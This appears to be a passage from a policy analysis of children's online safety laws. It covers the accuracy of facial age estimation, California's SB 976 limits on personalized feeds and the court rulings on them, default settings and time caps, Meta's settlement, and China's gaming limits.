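The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests these models on millions of official photographs, such as visa photographs and mugshots. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best average error on the same set of visa photographs fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 years in 2024. Accuracy also depends heavily on the type of photograph. For 18- to 24-year-olds, one model in the report's August 2025 edition was off by an average of 2.8 years on mugshots and 10.5 years on visa photographs.

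A regulator can't work out from an average error how many children will get through, so NIST reports a false positive rate, the share of people below an age limit whom the model places above a threshold. Its "Challenge 25" test, based on the practice of shops that ask anyone who looks under 25 for identification, counts minors whom the model estimates to be 25 or older. In NIST's first results, published in May 2024, the rates on one set of photographs ranged from 4.7 percent for the best model to 35.3 percent for the worst, according to Biometric Update. Two years later the lowest rate was 1.7 percent, give or take one point, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. That is a large improvement, but NIST uses archived photographs and doesn't test what happens when a teenager tries to fool the camera.

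A threshold close to the legal age gives much worse results. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial* (2025), which the Australian government funded, tested facial estimation on school students and on adults acting as mystery shoppers. For a limit of 16, it published these combined results for six providers:

| True age | Share judged to be 16 or over |
|---|---|
| Under 13 | 25% |
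| 13 | 38% |
| 14 | 59% |
| 15 | 73% |
| 16 | 86% |
| 17 | 91% |
| 18 | 98% |

Nearly three quarters of 15-year-olds passed the age check, and 14 percent of 16-year-olds failed it, though the trial's text puts the second figure at 8.5 percent. These figures overstate the checks' accuracy because the testers left out two providers that did consistently badly at this age limit.

The usual remedy is a buffer above the age limit. A platform with a limit of 16 could admit only people whom the model estimates to be at least 19 or 20, because the trial found that almost no users are wrongly admitted at that threshold. Many people aged 16 to 18 would then need a second proof of age, such as an identity document. According to the trial's report, anyone who expects the technology to enforce an exact age limit without a margin of error or a buffer misunderstands it.

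The trial's headline finding was that age estimation "can be done" in Australia. The Free Speech Union of Australia, a campaign group, objects that the trial team itself appointed the only peer reviewer. That is a fair reason to be wary of the headline finding, but little reason to doubt the table, which is much less favourable to the industry.

### What the errors mean on a large service

Suppose a service has 1,000,000 users, and 20 percent are minors. Its age check correctly identifies 90 percent of the minors but misclassifies 5 percent of the adults as minors.

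| | Flagged as minors | Treated as adults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 180,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Adults | 40,000 | 760,000 | 800,000 |
| Total | 220,000 | 780,000 | 1,000,000 |

The check protects 180,000 minors and misses 20,000. It also flags 40,000 adults, who make up 18 percent of everyone flagged (40,000 ÷ 220,000).

That share depends on both the check and who uses the service. On a business networking site where only 5 percent of a million users are minors, the same check would flag 45,000 minors and 47,500 adults, so just over half of the people flagged would be adults. A law that requires the same check everywhere will wrongly flag the largest share of users on the services with the smallest share of children.

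A stricter threshold misses fewer minors but wrongly flags more adults. If the service used Challenge 25 and matched the best NIST result, it would miss about 3,400 minors instead of 20,000, but it would also ask most adults under 25 for other proof of age. The harm to those adults depends on what the service does when it flags them. Getting a less personalized feed for a day until an appeal succeeds is a small loss, while losing an account with ten years of messages is a much larger one. California's draft rules require an appeals process.

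The Australian trial also found more false positives among people with darker skin. The trial defined a false positive as an underage user whom the system lets through, so children with darker skin would more often go unprotected. California's draft would bar companies from relying on a method with known differences of this kind unless they take reasonable measures to reduce them.

### Estimate ages or protect everyone

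California's design code lets companies avoid checking ages if they "apply the privacy and data protections afforded to children to all consumers". Otherwise, they must estimate the ages of child users with a certainty appropriate to the risks of their data practices. The UK Code gives companies a similar choice.

The trial judge had blocked this provision, reasoning that it would force companies to collect private information and would limit what they publish and what users see. In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit lifted that part of the injunction. It found nothing in the wording that restricts content, and noted that a company can publish whatever it likes without estimating ages if it gives every user the children's protections. California had also offered evidence of ways to estimate ages without collecting more data, which the trial judge had barely discussed.

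NetChoice relied on *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to verify visitors' ages but acknowledged that such checks incidentally burden adults. The Ninth Circuit replied that California's code, unlike the Texas law, does not make verification a condition of entry.

The ruling doesn't settle whether the provision is constitutional. NetChoice had challenged all of the provision's applications without building a record of what they were, so the court sent the question back. How certain a company must be of a user's age depends on the risks of its "data management practices", and the code's blocked risk-assessment duty uses the same phrase to cover harmful content. If the phrase has that meaning here too, the age provision may need First Amendment review after all. A drafter could avoid this problem by using a different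 phrase.

The option itself is worth copying. In the example above, a company that protected everyone would cover all 200,000 minors, including the 20,000 the check missed, and no adult would have to prove their age. A company that chose not to find out its users' ages would have to give more protection, whereas under an actual-knowledge trigger it gives less.

The drawback is that 800,000 adults get settings meant for children. This matters little for high-privacy defaults, which many adults might prefer. It matters much more for a feed that ignores a user's history, at least to the company. SB 976 will give companies a similar choice from 2027, since an app could show everyone an unpersonalized feed and check nobody's age. But a company that earns its money from personalized feeds will almost certainly check. Legislators who want to avoid mass age checks therefore need to choose protections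 that companies can afford to give everyone.

### Minimum ages and parental consent

Under minimum-age laws, a platform can't avoid checking ages by treating all its users as under 16, because it would have to close. Compliance therefore depends on the age check, and a user wrongly judged to be under 16 loses the whole account.

Platforms that don't take reasonable steps to enforce Australia's age limit of 16 face fines of up to A$49.5 million. In January 2026, soon after the law took effect, Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, reported that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. This shows that companies could identify many young users once the law required them to. The count doesn't measure how many children left, because one child can hold several accounts, and it omits children who passed as 16 or opened new accounts. The trial's figures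 suggest that a face check without a buffer would stop only about a quarter of 15-year-olds. A child who gets back in by posing as an adult also loses any settings the platform reserves for teenagers.

Other laws make children's access depend on a parent. Brazil has required platforms to link under-16s' accounts to a guardian since March 2026, as Ramokapane and colleagues report. Ohio requires a parent's permission before a child under 16 uses social media or gaming apps. In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, revived that law by two votes to one, finding that it did not violate the First Amendment, according to Stan (2026), in *US court rules Ohio can restrict children's use of social media*. Florida bars under-14s from some platforms and requires parental consent at 14 and 15, and in November 2025 the Eleventh Circuit let the state enforce its law while the case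 continued. Texas's app-store law requires age checks and parental consent for downloads. In the first ruling on that law, in December 2025, a federal judge blocked it and compared it to making every bookshop check customers' ages at the door.

Consent laws require a second check, to confirm that the person who consents is an adult responsible for the child. California's proposed definition of a parent sensibly includes a grandparent or step-parent the child lives with, but this gives the company more to verify.

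### Privacy, speech and exclusion

To prove they are adults, people may have to show their face or passport to a company they don't trust. Biometric Update reported that testers in the Australian trial found some providers building tools that would let regulators, police or coroners retrace how a person had verified their age. Those tools require providers to keep records that they could delete after a simple yes-or-no check.

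California's draft rules let a company collect only the data it needs to check a user's age. The company must use the data only for that purpose and delete it immediately afterwards. It may not make government identification the only method. EPIC (2025) argued in earlier comments that strict rules would encourage developers to invent less invasive methods. EPIC (2026) welcomed the draft as protective of both privacy and speech. These are good rules, though users can't see whether a company has deleted their photographs.

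Inferring a user's age doesn't require a photograph, and the trial judge in the SB 976 case found that some tools run in the background and require nothing from the user. But these tools work best for companies that already hold a lot of data about their users. A small forum that has never tracked its users would have to start collecting data about them or give everyone the protections meant for children.

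The free-speech objection is that adults will avoid lawful material if they must first prove their age, especially if they want to remain anonymous. In *Free Speech Coalition* the Supreme Court wrote that adults have "no First Amendment right to avoid age verification", but it was discussing sites with material that is obscene for minors. It is much less clear whether the same applies to a feed of cooking videos. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit declined to decide whether SB 976's age checks are constitutional, because California hadn't yet written the rules. The courts may soon have to decide, because SB 976 is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, as are the device-signal law and AB 1709, the law on addictive features for under-16s (Alajaji, *New York and California Age Gating Rules Go Into Effect*, Electronic Frontier Foundation, 2026).

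Ramokapane and colleagues raise a different objection, that age limits remove children but leave the harmful design in place. They describe Mats Steen, a Norwegian with a muscle-wasting disease who made close friends through the online game *World of Warcraft* as his movement became more restricted. His case counts heavily against minimum-age laws, because a ban would also cut off a 15-year-old in his position. Supporters of a ban can reply that children shouldn't have to wait for companies to redesign their products. The objection is much weaker against SB 976, which lets teenagers keep their accounts and friends but changes how companies choose what to show them.

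## Limits on the data a recommender may use

When a company knows, or has to assume, that a user is a child, the law can restrict what data about that child its recommender may use. The company may still optimize for watch time with the remaining data, since such a limit doesn't cap minutes or define a harm. The UK began with a default setting, and California and New York have gone further by banning personalized feeds for minors unless a parent consents.

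### Profiling off by default

Standard 12 of the UK Code requires companies to switch off, by default, any option that relies on profiling, unless they can demonstrate a compelling reason to leave it on, taking account of the best interests of the child. A company that profiles a child must also have measures to protect the child from harmful effects, particularly from content that damages health or wellbeing. Under the ICO's guidance, a company is responsible for what it recommends based on a child's viewing history, even if other users made the videos. It bears more responsibility for recommending a video than it would if the child had searched for the same one.

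The standard has a large gap. The ICO doesn't expect an off switch for profiling that is essential to the core service the child asked for, and a short-video app can argue that a personalized feed is its core service. A teenager can also turn profiling back on.

California's 2022 code copied this limit, and the courts blocked it, partly because its exception depended on "best interests". SB 976 defines the feeds it forbids by the data that goes into them, and it has no "best interests" exception.

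### The addictive-feed definition

Under SB 976, a feed is addictive if it contains multiple pieces of media that users made or shared, and the service recommends, selects or prioritizes them "based, in whole or in part," on information associated with the user or the user's device. Because of the words "in part," a feed that ranks almost entirely by popularity but gives a small weight to the child's history still counts as addictive.

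The law covers any service that offers such a feed as a significant part of its business, whether or not it is a social media platform. It excludes sites where users only trade or review products, and feeds that mainly serve cloud storage. A streaming service that carries only studio films also seems to fall outside the definition, because users neither make nor share the films. Disney+ could therefore probably keep using a child's history to rank its homepage.

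A company may show a minor an addictive feed if it has "verifiable parental consent". The ban then no longer restricts which data the feed may use, so the app in the toy case goes back to showing clip A. YouTube argued that the related term "verified parent" was too vague, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California replied that "verify" has a plain meaning.

New York's SAFE for Kids Act, signed three months before SB 976, has nearly the same definition and the same exception for parental consent. The state's Attorney General released the final rules on 28 July 2026, and the Act takes effect on 25 January 2027, according to Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules* (2026). Vielkind's *NY social media users face age authentication requirement starting in January* (2026) describes the restricted feeds as those that draw on a user's previous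 likes or engagements, but the statutory definition also covers other information about the user.

A day after the rules were released, NetChoice vice president Amy Bos objected in *New York's Final SAFE for Kids Rules Cement an Unconstitutional Censorship Regime* that New York "doesn't need to replace parents". This is a weak objection to the feed provision, which leaves the final decision to a parent. A better objection is that many parents will never get round to consenting, so the state will decide for them by setting the default.

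### What an engineer has to change

A personalized recommender estimates m(i, u), the minutes that user u would watch clip i. To comply for a minor without parental consent, an engineer has to replace this with m(i), an estimate that depends only on the clip. The change affects both retrieval and ranking, because the definition of an addictive feed covers selecting media as well as ranking it. If the retrieval stage still used the child's history to pick 120 candidates out of millions, the feed would still be an addictive feed even if the app showed those 120 in random order.

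SB 976's exceptions, as the district court and the Ninth Circuit describe them, leave the engineer with these signals:

| Information | May it order a minor's feed without parental consent? |
|---|---|
| What the child has watched, liked or skipped | No |
| Interests or other traits stored in the child's profile | No |
| A search the child types | Yes, if the service doesn't tie the search terms to the child or the device |
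| Accounts the child has asked to see | Yes, if no other information about the child affects the selection |
| The child's request to block or demote a creator | Yes |
| The next video in a creator's existing series | Yes, if it doesn't play automatically |
| Privacy and accessibility settings, technical facts about the device | Yes |
| A device signal that the user is a minor | Yes |
| Upload time, total views, average watch time | Yes, since these describe the clip and not the user |

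The exception for followed accounts is narrow. If a child follows forty football accounts, the app may show their posts with the newest or most viewed first. If it moves up the posts she is most likely to finish, it has used other information about her and loses the exception. Temporary information is exempt only if it doesn't concern the user's earlier activity on the platform, so a short-video app can't adapt during a session when a child skips three cooking videos in a row.

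The feed ban doesn't stop the company from recording what the child watches. The company can add her viewing time to its averages and use those averages to rank clips for everyone else.

### What the limit does to watch time

The averages in the toy case could come from two equal groups of users. Users in the first group, like the child, would watch clip A for four minutes and clip B for two. Those in the second would skip A at once and watch B for three minutes. Averaged over both groups, A gets two minutes and B gets two and a half.

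| | Users like this child | Other users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized feed | Clip A, 4 minutes | Clip B, 3 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Feed ranked by average watch time | Clip B, 2 minutes | Clip B, 3 minutes | 2.5 minutes |

Without personal data the child's viewing time halves, and the other group notices no difference. In general:

average over users of [max over clips of m(i, u)] ≥ max over clips of [average over users of m(i, u)]

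The left side is what the app gets by choosing the best clip for each user, and the right side is what it gets by choosing one clip for all of them. The difference, one minute here, is how much the optimizer gains from the data. It is large when users' tastes differ and zero when the same clip suits everyone best.

An input limit mainly helps by preventing the recommender from targeting what holds a particular child's attention. If a girl keeps watching dieting videos after midnight, the recommender can't use that history to show her more of them. The limit is also fairly easy to check, since an inspector with access to the system can list the data that the ranking model receives.

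But the recommender still maximizes watch time, so if clip B is a dangerous stunt, the app shows it to every child. The limit helps least when children have similar tastes. SB 976 lets an app use a signal that the user is a minor, so the app could apparently rank clips for minors by the average watch time of minors. If seven in eight minors share this child's tastes, minors watch A for three and a half minutes on average and B for about two. The app then shows her clip A, as it would without the limit.

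### Experiments with non-personalized feeds

Around the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues randomly gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, while others kept the ranked feed (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023). Over three months, the chronological group spent substantially less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. Their political attitudes didn't measurably change.

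An earlier internal test at Facebook partly conflicts with the 2020 experiment. The journalist Alex Kantrowitz reported in 2021, from leaked documents, that the company had switched off news-feed ranking for a small share of users in 2018. Those users interacted less and hid more posts, but spent more time scrolling, apparently in search of something interesting. This suggests that a worse feed doesn't always reduce the time people spend on it, though the 2020 experiment deserves more weight because its methods are public.

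*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological one. The engagement-based feed amplified angry, hostile political posts, and users did not prefer the political posts it picked for them. This supports the view that predicted engagement is a poor guide to what people want, at least in politics.

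These studies tested feeds that show posts in time order. The toy app ranks by overall popularity, and the closest experiment to that comes from online shopping. In *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (2024), Sun, Yuan and colleagues removed personal data from the homepage recommendations of a random sample of customers at the Chinese company Alibaba. The recommendations shifted towards popular products, clicks on them fell by about three quarters, and browsing on the homepage fell by about a third. The effect on short videos could well be smaller, because a shopper arrives wanting something particular, while a bored teenager may settle for whatever is popular. The social media experiments studied adults, and none of this work measured children's sleep or mood, which the laws are meant to improve.

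### Why the definition survived its first challenge

NetChoice challenged SB 976 before the feed limits took effect. It argued that the law was vague and violated the First Amendment on its face, meaning in so many of its applications that no one should have to obey it. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit rejected both arguments against the feed provisions.

The vagueness argument against SB 976 failed because the law defines an "addictive" feed without relying on that word or a synonym. The judges accepted that a ban on "addictive" algorithms might be too vague without such a definition. NetChoice said it was unclear whether the law covered a feed of followed accounts, and the court pointed to the exception for creators the user has asked to see. It may sometimes be hard to tell whether a feed also uses other information, but that is a dispute about the facts of one feed, and the legal test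 stays the same. California's design code failed on vagueness because even someone who knew all the facts could not say what "materially detrimental" meant.

NetChoice's First Amendment argument failed for lack of proof. A party challenging a law on its face has to establish everything the law covers, then show that its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh the rest. NetChoice named six platforms and described how three of them worked. The court wondered about ESPN, the *Wall Street Journal*, Neopets, chess.com and Airbnb, and conceded that the required showing might be unrealistic. The ruling therefore gives little support to the claim that the law is constitutional, a question the court left for companies willing to explain their own algorithms. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice's Attack on California's Addictive Feed Regulation* explains that the temporary order suspending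 the law during the appeal was due to end after the decision.

### Whether a personalized feed is speech

Meta, TikTok and Google, which owns YouTube, then sued separately. They rely on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court wrote that a platform expresses itself when it compiles other people's posts according to its own content rules. Meta (2025) argued in its complaint that SB 976 stops it from giving teenagers the same "edited compilations" that *Moody* protects. But the Court expressly did not address feeds that respond only to how users behave online.

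Judge Edward Davila ruled in August 2026 that the companies' feeds are probably unprotected. Each company had said its feed conveys a message like "we think you will find this interesting". Davila answered that predictions about the user determine what the feed shows, which makes it "merely a mirror" of users' own perceived interests. For example, a run of cat videos reflects a prediction about the user, not the executives' opinion of cats.

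The companies replied that people design these systems and choose their objectives, including maximum engagement. Davila found no message in that choice either. The companies also argued that ranking is inseparable from content moderation, which *Moody* does protect. Their own filings made this hard to believe, because all three described first applying written rules, such as a ban on hate speech, and then ranking the remaining items for each user. SB 976 does not regulate the first step.

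Their best argument came from *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that barred drug companies from using data about doctors' prescriptions in their marketing. If a state can't stop companies from using data to make a sales pitch more persuasive, it is hard to see why it can stop them from using data to make a feed more interesting. Davila reasoned that *Sorrell* was different because marketing was already speech, whereas a feed that could contain anything has no particular message for the data to improve. That distinction holds only if he is right that the feed isn't expressive, so an appeals court that disagreed on that point would have to take *Sorrell* seriously.

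The companies also relied on their users' right to receive information. YouTube hosts 20 billion videos, and a child can't search for a video without some idea that it exists. Davila answered that minors can still search, and the Ninth Circuit had noted that they can also follow creators. This is a fair answer to a claim of censorship, but it is less satisfying for a child who would never think to search for a violin lesson but would have come across one in her feed.

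The word "mirror" overstates how well a recommender reflects a child's interests. The toy app shows clip A because it keeps the child watching for four minutes, whether or not she would call it one of her interests or be glad afterwards that she had watched it. The legal argument doesn't need the metaphor, though. It is enough that nobody at the company, and no policy the company has written, favors clip A's content.

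A week after the ruling, the companies asked Davila to suspend the law while they appealed. Meta argued that the restrictions would make Facebook and Instagram "unrecognizable", according to MediaPost's *Social Platforms Make New Push To Block Law Restricting Recommendations* (2026). That may well be true for teenagers, but it mainly shows how much the two services depend on personal data, and the legislature wanted a large change to the product. Davila refused again, saying that algorithms which predict "interesting" content aren't protected speech, as Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* reports. In September the companies took the request to the Ninth Circuit, according to MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026). California filed its defence there on 6 October, calling personalized feeds "habit-forming",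 and the appeal was still open when MediaPost reported the filing two days later. Davila's ruling is preliminary, and he warned that further evidence could still show the provisions to be unconstitutional.

### Personal data that would protect a child

Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, warned on its campaign page *Stop CA's Toxic Feeds Bill* that SB 976 would stop platforms from giving teenagers age-appropriate feeds. It argued that chronological feeds put the loudest voices first, including bullies. Much of this doesn't match the law's wording. SB 976 doesn't require chronological order, and platforms may remove or demote bullying for everyone. In Davila's reading, the exception for signals that a user is a minor also appears to allow age-appropriate feeds.

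The objection is much stronger when content is harmless to most children and dangerous to a few. Suppose clip A, now the most popular of the three, is a dieting video that most teenagers watch without trouble. A feed ranked by averages shows it to everyone, including a fifteen-year-old recovering from an eating disorder. A recommender that used her history could leave it out, but SB 976 forbids the app to use that history, since moving A down for her means moving B up. She can block the creator, but only after she has seen the video, and only if she has the presence of mind to do it. If her parent consents to personalization, the app may use her history to protect her, but it may also use it to find out which dieting videos she can't stop watching.

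As written, the UK Code deals better with profiling meant to protect children. The ICO accepts safeguarding duties as a compelling reason to turn profiling on by default, and a company that profiles a child must guard against harmful recommendations. The drawback is that the company decides what counts as protection.

A legislature could amend a law like SB 976 to let a company use a child's data to remove items from a feed but not to promote them. The company would rank clips by their averages and then apply a personal filter. But if it could remove any clip, it could still promote one by removing the others. For example, if the app removed clips B and C as "unsuitable" for a girl, she would see only A. The exception would therefore need a published list of the categories a company may filter, such as dieting or self-harm, and a ban on using watch time to decide what to filter.

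Such an amendment might also be wise for constitutional reasons. The Ninth Circuit observed that the more an algorithm carries out human editorial directions, the more likely it is to be expressive. A company that programmed its feed to keep dieting videos away from vulnerable teenagers would be making the kind of value judgment that Davila couldn't find in the cat videos. California's ban is therefore easier to defend when applied to a feed that pursues only engagement than to one that uses a child's data to protect that child.

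## Default settings, banned features and time limits

Even if a recommender uses no data about a child, an app can keep the child watching through autoplay, midnight notifications or infinite scroll. Legislators can limit these features in four ways. A ban removes a feature from children's accounts, and nobody can restore it. A default turns the feature off at the start but lets someone turn it back on. A tool leaves the feature on but lets the child or a parent turn it off. A cap limits how much the child may use the service without changing its features.

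A settlement that Meta signed with 52 attorneys general in August 2026 uses all four kinds of restriction. According to EPIC, Meta will prohibit filters that mimic cosmetic surgery, hide like counts by default, give teenagers an option to disable autoplay, and limit under-18s to two hours a day unless a parent raises the limit. The California Attorney General's Office says Meta settled about a week after the trial began. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) notes that the company admitted no wrongdoing. Meta accepted stronger restrictions on time and cosmetic filters, and the weakest on autoplay, which stays on unless a teenager or parent turns it off.

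### How often people change a default

Defaults are stronger than optional tools only because most people leave settings alone. Two regulators have described this behaviour, though neither gave a figure. The ICO (2022) wrote in the UK Code that many children never change their privacy settings, and the European Commission (2025) gave the same reason for relying on defaults in its guidelines on Article 28 of the Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to protect minors.

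The best-known measurement of the effect of defaults comes from American pensions. In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a company that began enrolling new employees in its retirement plan automatically. About 86 percent of them took part, compared with 49 percent of employees hired shortly before the change, although everyone in both groups was free to join or leave. Uptake of optional tools can be low. Evan Spiegel, the chief executive of Snap, told the US Senate in January 2024 that about 200,000 parents were using Snapchat's parental controls. The app had around 20 million teenage users in the United States.

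Suppose an app has 100,000 young users and 5 percent of them ever change the autoplay setting from its default.

| Instrument | Children without autoplay |
|---|---|
| Tool to switch autoplay off | 5,000 |
| Autoplay off by default | 95,000 |
| Autoplay off by default, but the company persuades 60 percent to switch it on | 40,000 |
| Ban on autoplay | 100,000 |

The third row is a serious problem for defaults. Nobody was trying to talk the employees out of their pensions, but a video company wants the child to change the setting, can ask every day, and can run A/B tests to find the most persuasive wording. The European Commission cites two articles as evidence that users keep their defaults, but one of them, Lauren Willis's *Why Not Privacy by Default?* (2014), largely warns about this problem. Willis argued that a default against online tracking would probably fail because companies that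 wanted to track people could easily persuade them to opt out. American banks had recently done something similar. When the Federal Reserve required them in 2010 to get customers' consent before charging overdraft fees on everyday card payments, they campaigned to get it, and many of the most frequent overdrafters consented.

The children who switch autoplay back on may also be the ones whose viewing it prolongs most. If so, much of the sleep loss that worried legislators could continue even if 95 percent of children left the default alone.

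A default therefore needs a second rule that stops the company from pushing users to change it. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to an age-appropriate design code* (2025) forbids companies to prompt a minor to weaken a privacy setting unless the change is strictly necessary for something the minor has asked for. It also forbids a single switch that weakens all the settings at once. The European Commission wants companies to present such choices neutrally, let children change a setting for one session only, and let them undo a change with one click. The ICO asks for a similar choice between a temporary and a permanent change, and requires any new setting introduced in a software update to start at high privacy.

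The strength of a default also depends on who can change it. Children can generally change the defaults themselves in the UK, the EU and Vermont, but under SB 976 only a parent can. If a child's parents never open the settings, the default works much like a ban.

### What the codes require of each feature

Standard 7 of the UK Code requires "high privacy" settings by default unless there is a compelling reason for a different setting, the same exception as in the standard on profiling. Under the default, other users can see a child's data only if the child changes the setting. Like standard 5, standard 7 doesn't apply to features that use no personal data.

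In its consultation draft of April 2019, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) told companies not to use nudge techniques (designs that steer people towards the option the designer prefers) to make children give up data, weaken their privacy protections or "extend their use". It named likes and streaks as reward loops that keep users engaged. The final version, now standard 13, covers only nudges to give up unnecessary data or weaken privacy protections. The ICO dropped the phrase about extending use and the passage on likes and streaks.

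Part of the idea remained in standard 5's advice on autoplay and on rewards for extended play. The loss is also smaller than the headline suggests, because the draft's detailed guidance was directed at reward loops that keep children engaged so that the company can collect more of their data. A data protection regulator would have struggled to act against a streak counter that collected no data. Still, designers could have understood the instruction "do not extend their use" without a lawyer, and the final Code contains no instruction as clear.

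The main provisions compare as follows:

| Feature | UK Code | EU guidelines | Vermont's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private accounts | Others see a child's data only if the child allows it | Only accounts the child has accepted can see posts and profile | Hidden from known adults unless the child allows it |
| Autoplay | Avoid it if it uses personal data | Off by default | Left to the Attorney General's rules |
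| Infinite scroll | A "sticky" feature, a concern if it uses personal data | Minors should not encounter it | Left to the Attorney General's rules |
| Notifications | The same | Off by default, and always off during core sleep hours | Off by default, and banned from midnight to 6 a.m. |
| Streaks | Avoid rewards for extended play that use personal data | Off by default | Left to the Attorney General's rules |
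| Nudges | None towards giving up data or privacy | None towards weaker settings | No prompts to weaken privacy settings |

The Vermont and European private-account rules are similar, but they block different people. Vermont's rule applies to a "known adult", meaning someone the company actually knows to be an adult or has labelled as one after an age check, so a man who passes as sixteen could see a girl's account. Under the European wording, he couldn't see it until she accepted him, whatever age the platform had recorded for him.

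The European guidelines are the most detailed of the three, and they limit even the notifications that a child has chosen to receive. Such notifications may concern only the child's direct contacts and accounts that the child follows or engages with, and they must name the person they come from, so an app could not invent a reason to call the child back. The guidelines are less clear about autoplay. Under one paragraph it is off by default, which implies that a child may turn it on. Another comes close to a ban, advising companies not to expose minors to engagement features that may lead to overuse, such as videos that play automatically. The same paragraph covers "virtual rewards" for repeated actions, so it is also unclear whether a child may turn on streaks. Companies will prefer the reading that lets the child turn the feature on. The guidelines also tell companies to consider removing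 some features from minors' accounts altogether, but leave that decision to them.

The guidelines are voluntary, and following them doesn't guarantee compliance with Article 28. But the Commission will use them to judge whether a platform complies, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines protection minors*.

Nebraska's law relies more on tools. It lets minors switch off features, such as infinite scroll, that encourage them to use a service more often or for longer. The wording covers many features, but an off switch is the weakest way to limit them. The law also covers fewer companies. Future of Privacy Forum's *AADC Comparison Chart Nebraska vs. Vermont* (2025) notes that it applies only to businesses that earn at least half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data, which could leave out many platforms that rely on subscriptions or advertising.

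### SB 976's defaults in court

Besides restricting feeds, SB 976 required platforms to hide like counts from minors, make minors' accounts private, and restrict notifications at night and during school hours. A parent could lift any of these restrictions. The courts treated the three provisions quite differently.

The trial judge let the like-count provision stand, but the Ninth Circuit reversed that ruling in September 2025. Under the provision, a platform could show a child a post and presumably tell her that other people had reacted to it, but not how many. The court reasoned that the ban therefore depended on what the platform communicated, which made it content-based. American courts apply strict scrutiny to such restrictions, so the state has to choose the least restrictive way of reaching its goal. In the court's view, California had less restrictive options, such as encouraging platforms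 to offer voluntary filters for like counts or teaching children and parents about them.

The court ruled against the provision even though parents could turn the default off. This part of the ruling pushes legislators towards voluntary filters, the option that the fewest families use. A voluntary filter restricts less speech than a default does, but it also protects far fewer children if few of them switch it on, and the court didn't discuss how many would.

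The private-account provision survived. NetChoice argued that it discriminated between speakers, since a child's friends could see and answer her posts but strangers could not. The judges replied that such a distinction matters only if it is a way of controlling content, and a friend may send her any message that a stranger could. They applied intermediate scrutiny, a test that is easier for a law to pass and allows some imprecision. They accepted that a child who can't seek the approval of a worldwide audience will probably spend less time on the platform, and they did not require the provision to stop her from reaching strangers through other services.

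Judge Davila blocked the notification limit in December 2024, and California did not appeal that ruling to the Ninth Circuit. He objected to which companies the limit covered. It applied only to services with addictive feeds, so the sports network ESPN could alert a child to a result in the middle of the night, but Facebook could not send the same alert. That distinction made little sense if the state was concerned about children's sleep.

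These three results suggest to drafters that it is safer to regulate what software does than what it displays. A rule that "the app may not start a video until the user asks for it" applies to every video alike, so it resembles the private-account provision more than the like-count one. In the homework app, a law that forbade the streak counter to display "200 days" would restrict a message, much as the like-count provision did. A law that required the app to let the child make up a missed day would change how the counter works but leave the app free to display any number. By the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the second law should be easier to defend, and it would also deal with the midnight deadline that was keeping the child up.

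A law that describes a feature neutrally can still restrict speech. California could avoid singling out the number of likes by banning the like button for minors, but this would suppress more speech, because pressing the button also expresses something. The Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held in 2013 that a "like" on Facebook is protected speech.

The notification ruling shows the risk of restricting only some of the services that send notifications. Vermont's ban on notifications between midnight and 6 a.m. improves on this by not being limited to services with addictive feeds. But the Vermont General Assembly exempted organizations that mainly do journalism and companies that earn most of their revenue offline. A newspaper could still send a child a football result during those hours, and NetChoice could challenge the ban with much the same argument. The legislature would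 do better to cover every app that sends notifications to minors, with an exception for emergencies.

Meta's settlement requires the company to hide like counts by default, which is roughly what the Ninth Circuit said California could not require by statute. A company can agree to a restriction that a legislature can't impose, but the agreement binds only that company.

### Caps on time

SB 976 limits children to one hour a day on addictive feeds by default, though a verified parent can change the limit. Because the law bars addictive feeds for children without parental consent, the limit matters mainly to children whose parents have allowed personalization. It does not restrict time on unpersonalized feeds. The Ninth Circuit grouped the one-hour default with the law's other provisions on personalized feeds and did not block any of them.

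Once a child reaches a 60-minute daily cap, the company can't increase her viewing time by making the feed more gripping. But a child who watches for 20 minutes could still watch for another 40, so the company has a strong incentive to keep optimizing the feed for her. It can also show more advertisements per minute.

Separate caps for each service also allow high total use. A child with five apps could spend five hours on feeds, one hour on each, without breaking SB 976's default. Meta's limit is somewhat better because its 120 minutes cover Instagram and Facebook together, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office in *AG Campbell reaches landmark settlement with Meta that requires design changes*. The settlement also blocks teenagers' access from midnight to 6 a.m. But a teenager can still switch to TikTok and get past its 60-minute limit by entering a passcode. Meta (2026)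 said its measures would be truly effective only if TikTok and YouTube adopted them too, and EPIC reports that about 30 percent of the settlement money depends on those two companies doing so and making payments of their own. Meta is right that children can switch apps, though it would also like its competitors to share the burden.

### China's limits on gaming

China has tried much stricter caps. From November 2019, the National Press and Publication Administration, which regulates games, limited under-18s to 90 minutes of online gaming a day, or three hours on public holidays, and barred them from playing between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. Companies had to register players under their real names. In September 2021, the regulator cut the limit to one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., and only on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays.

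Under the 2021 rule, time limits don't add up across games, because every game is open to minors during the same hour. A child with five games still gets only one hour of play in an evening. Parents cannot override the rule, although they can give a child a phone that is logged in to an adult's account.

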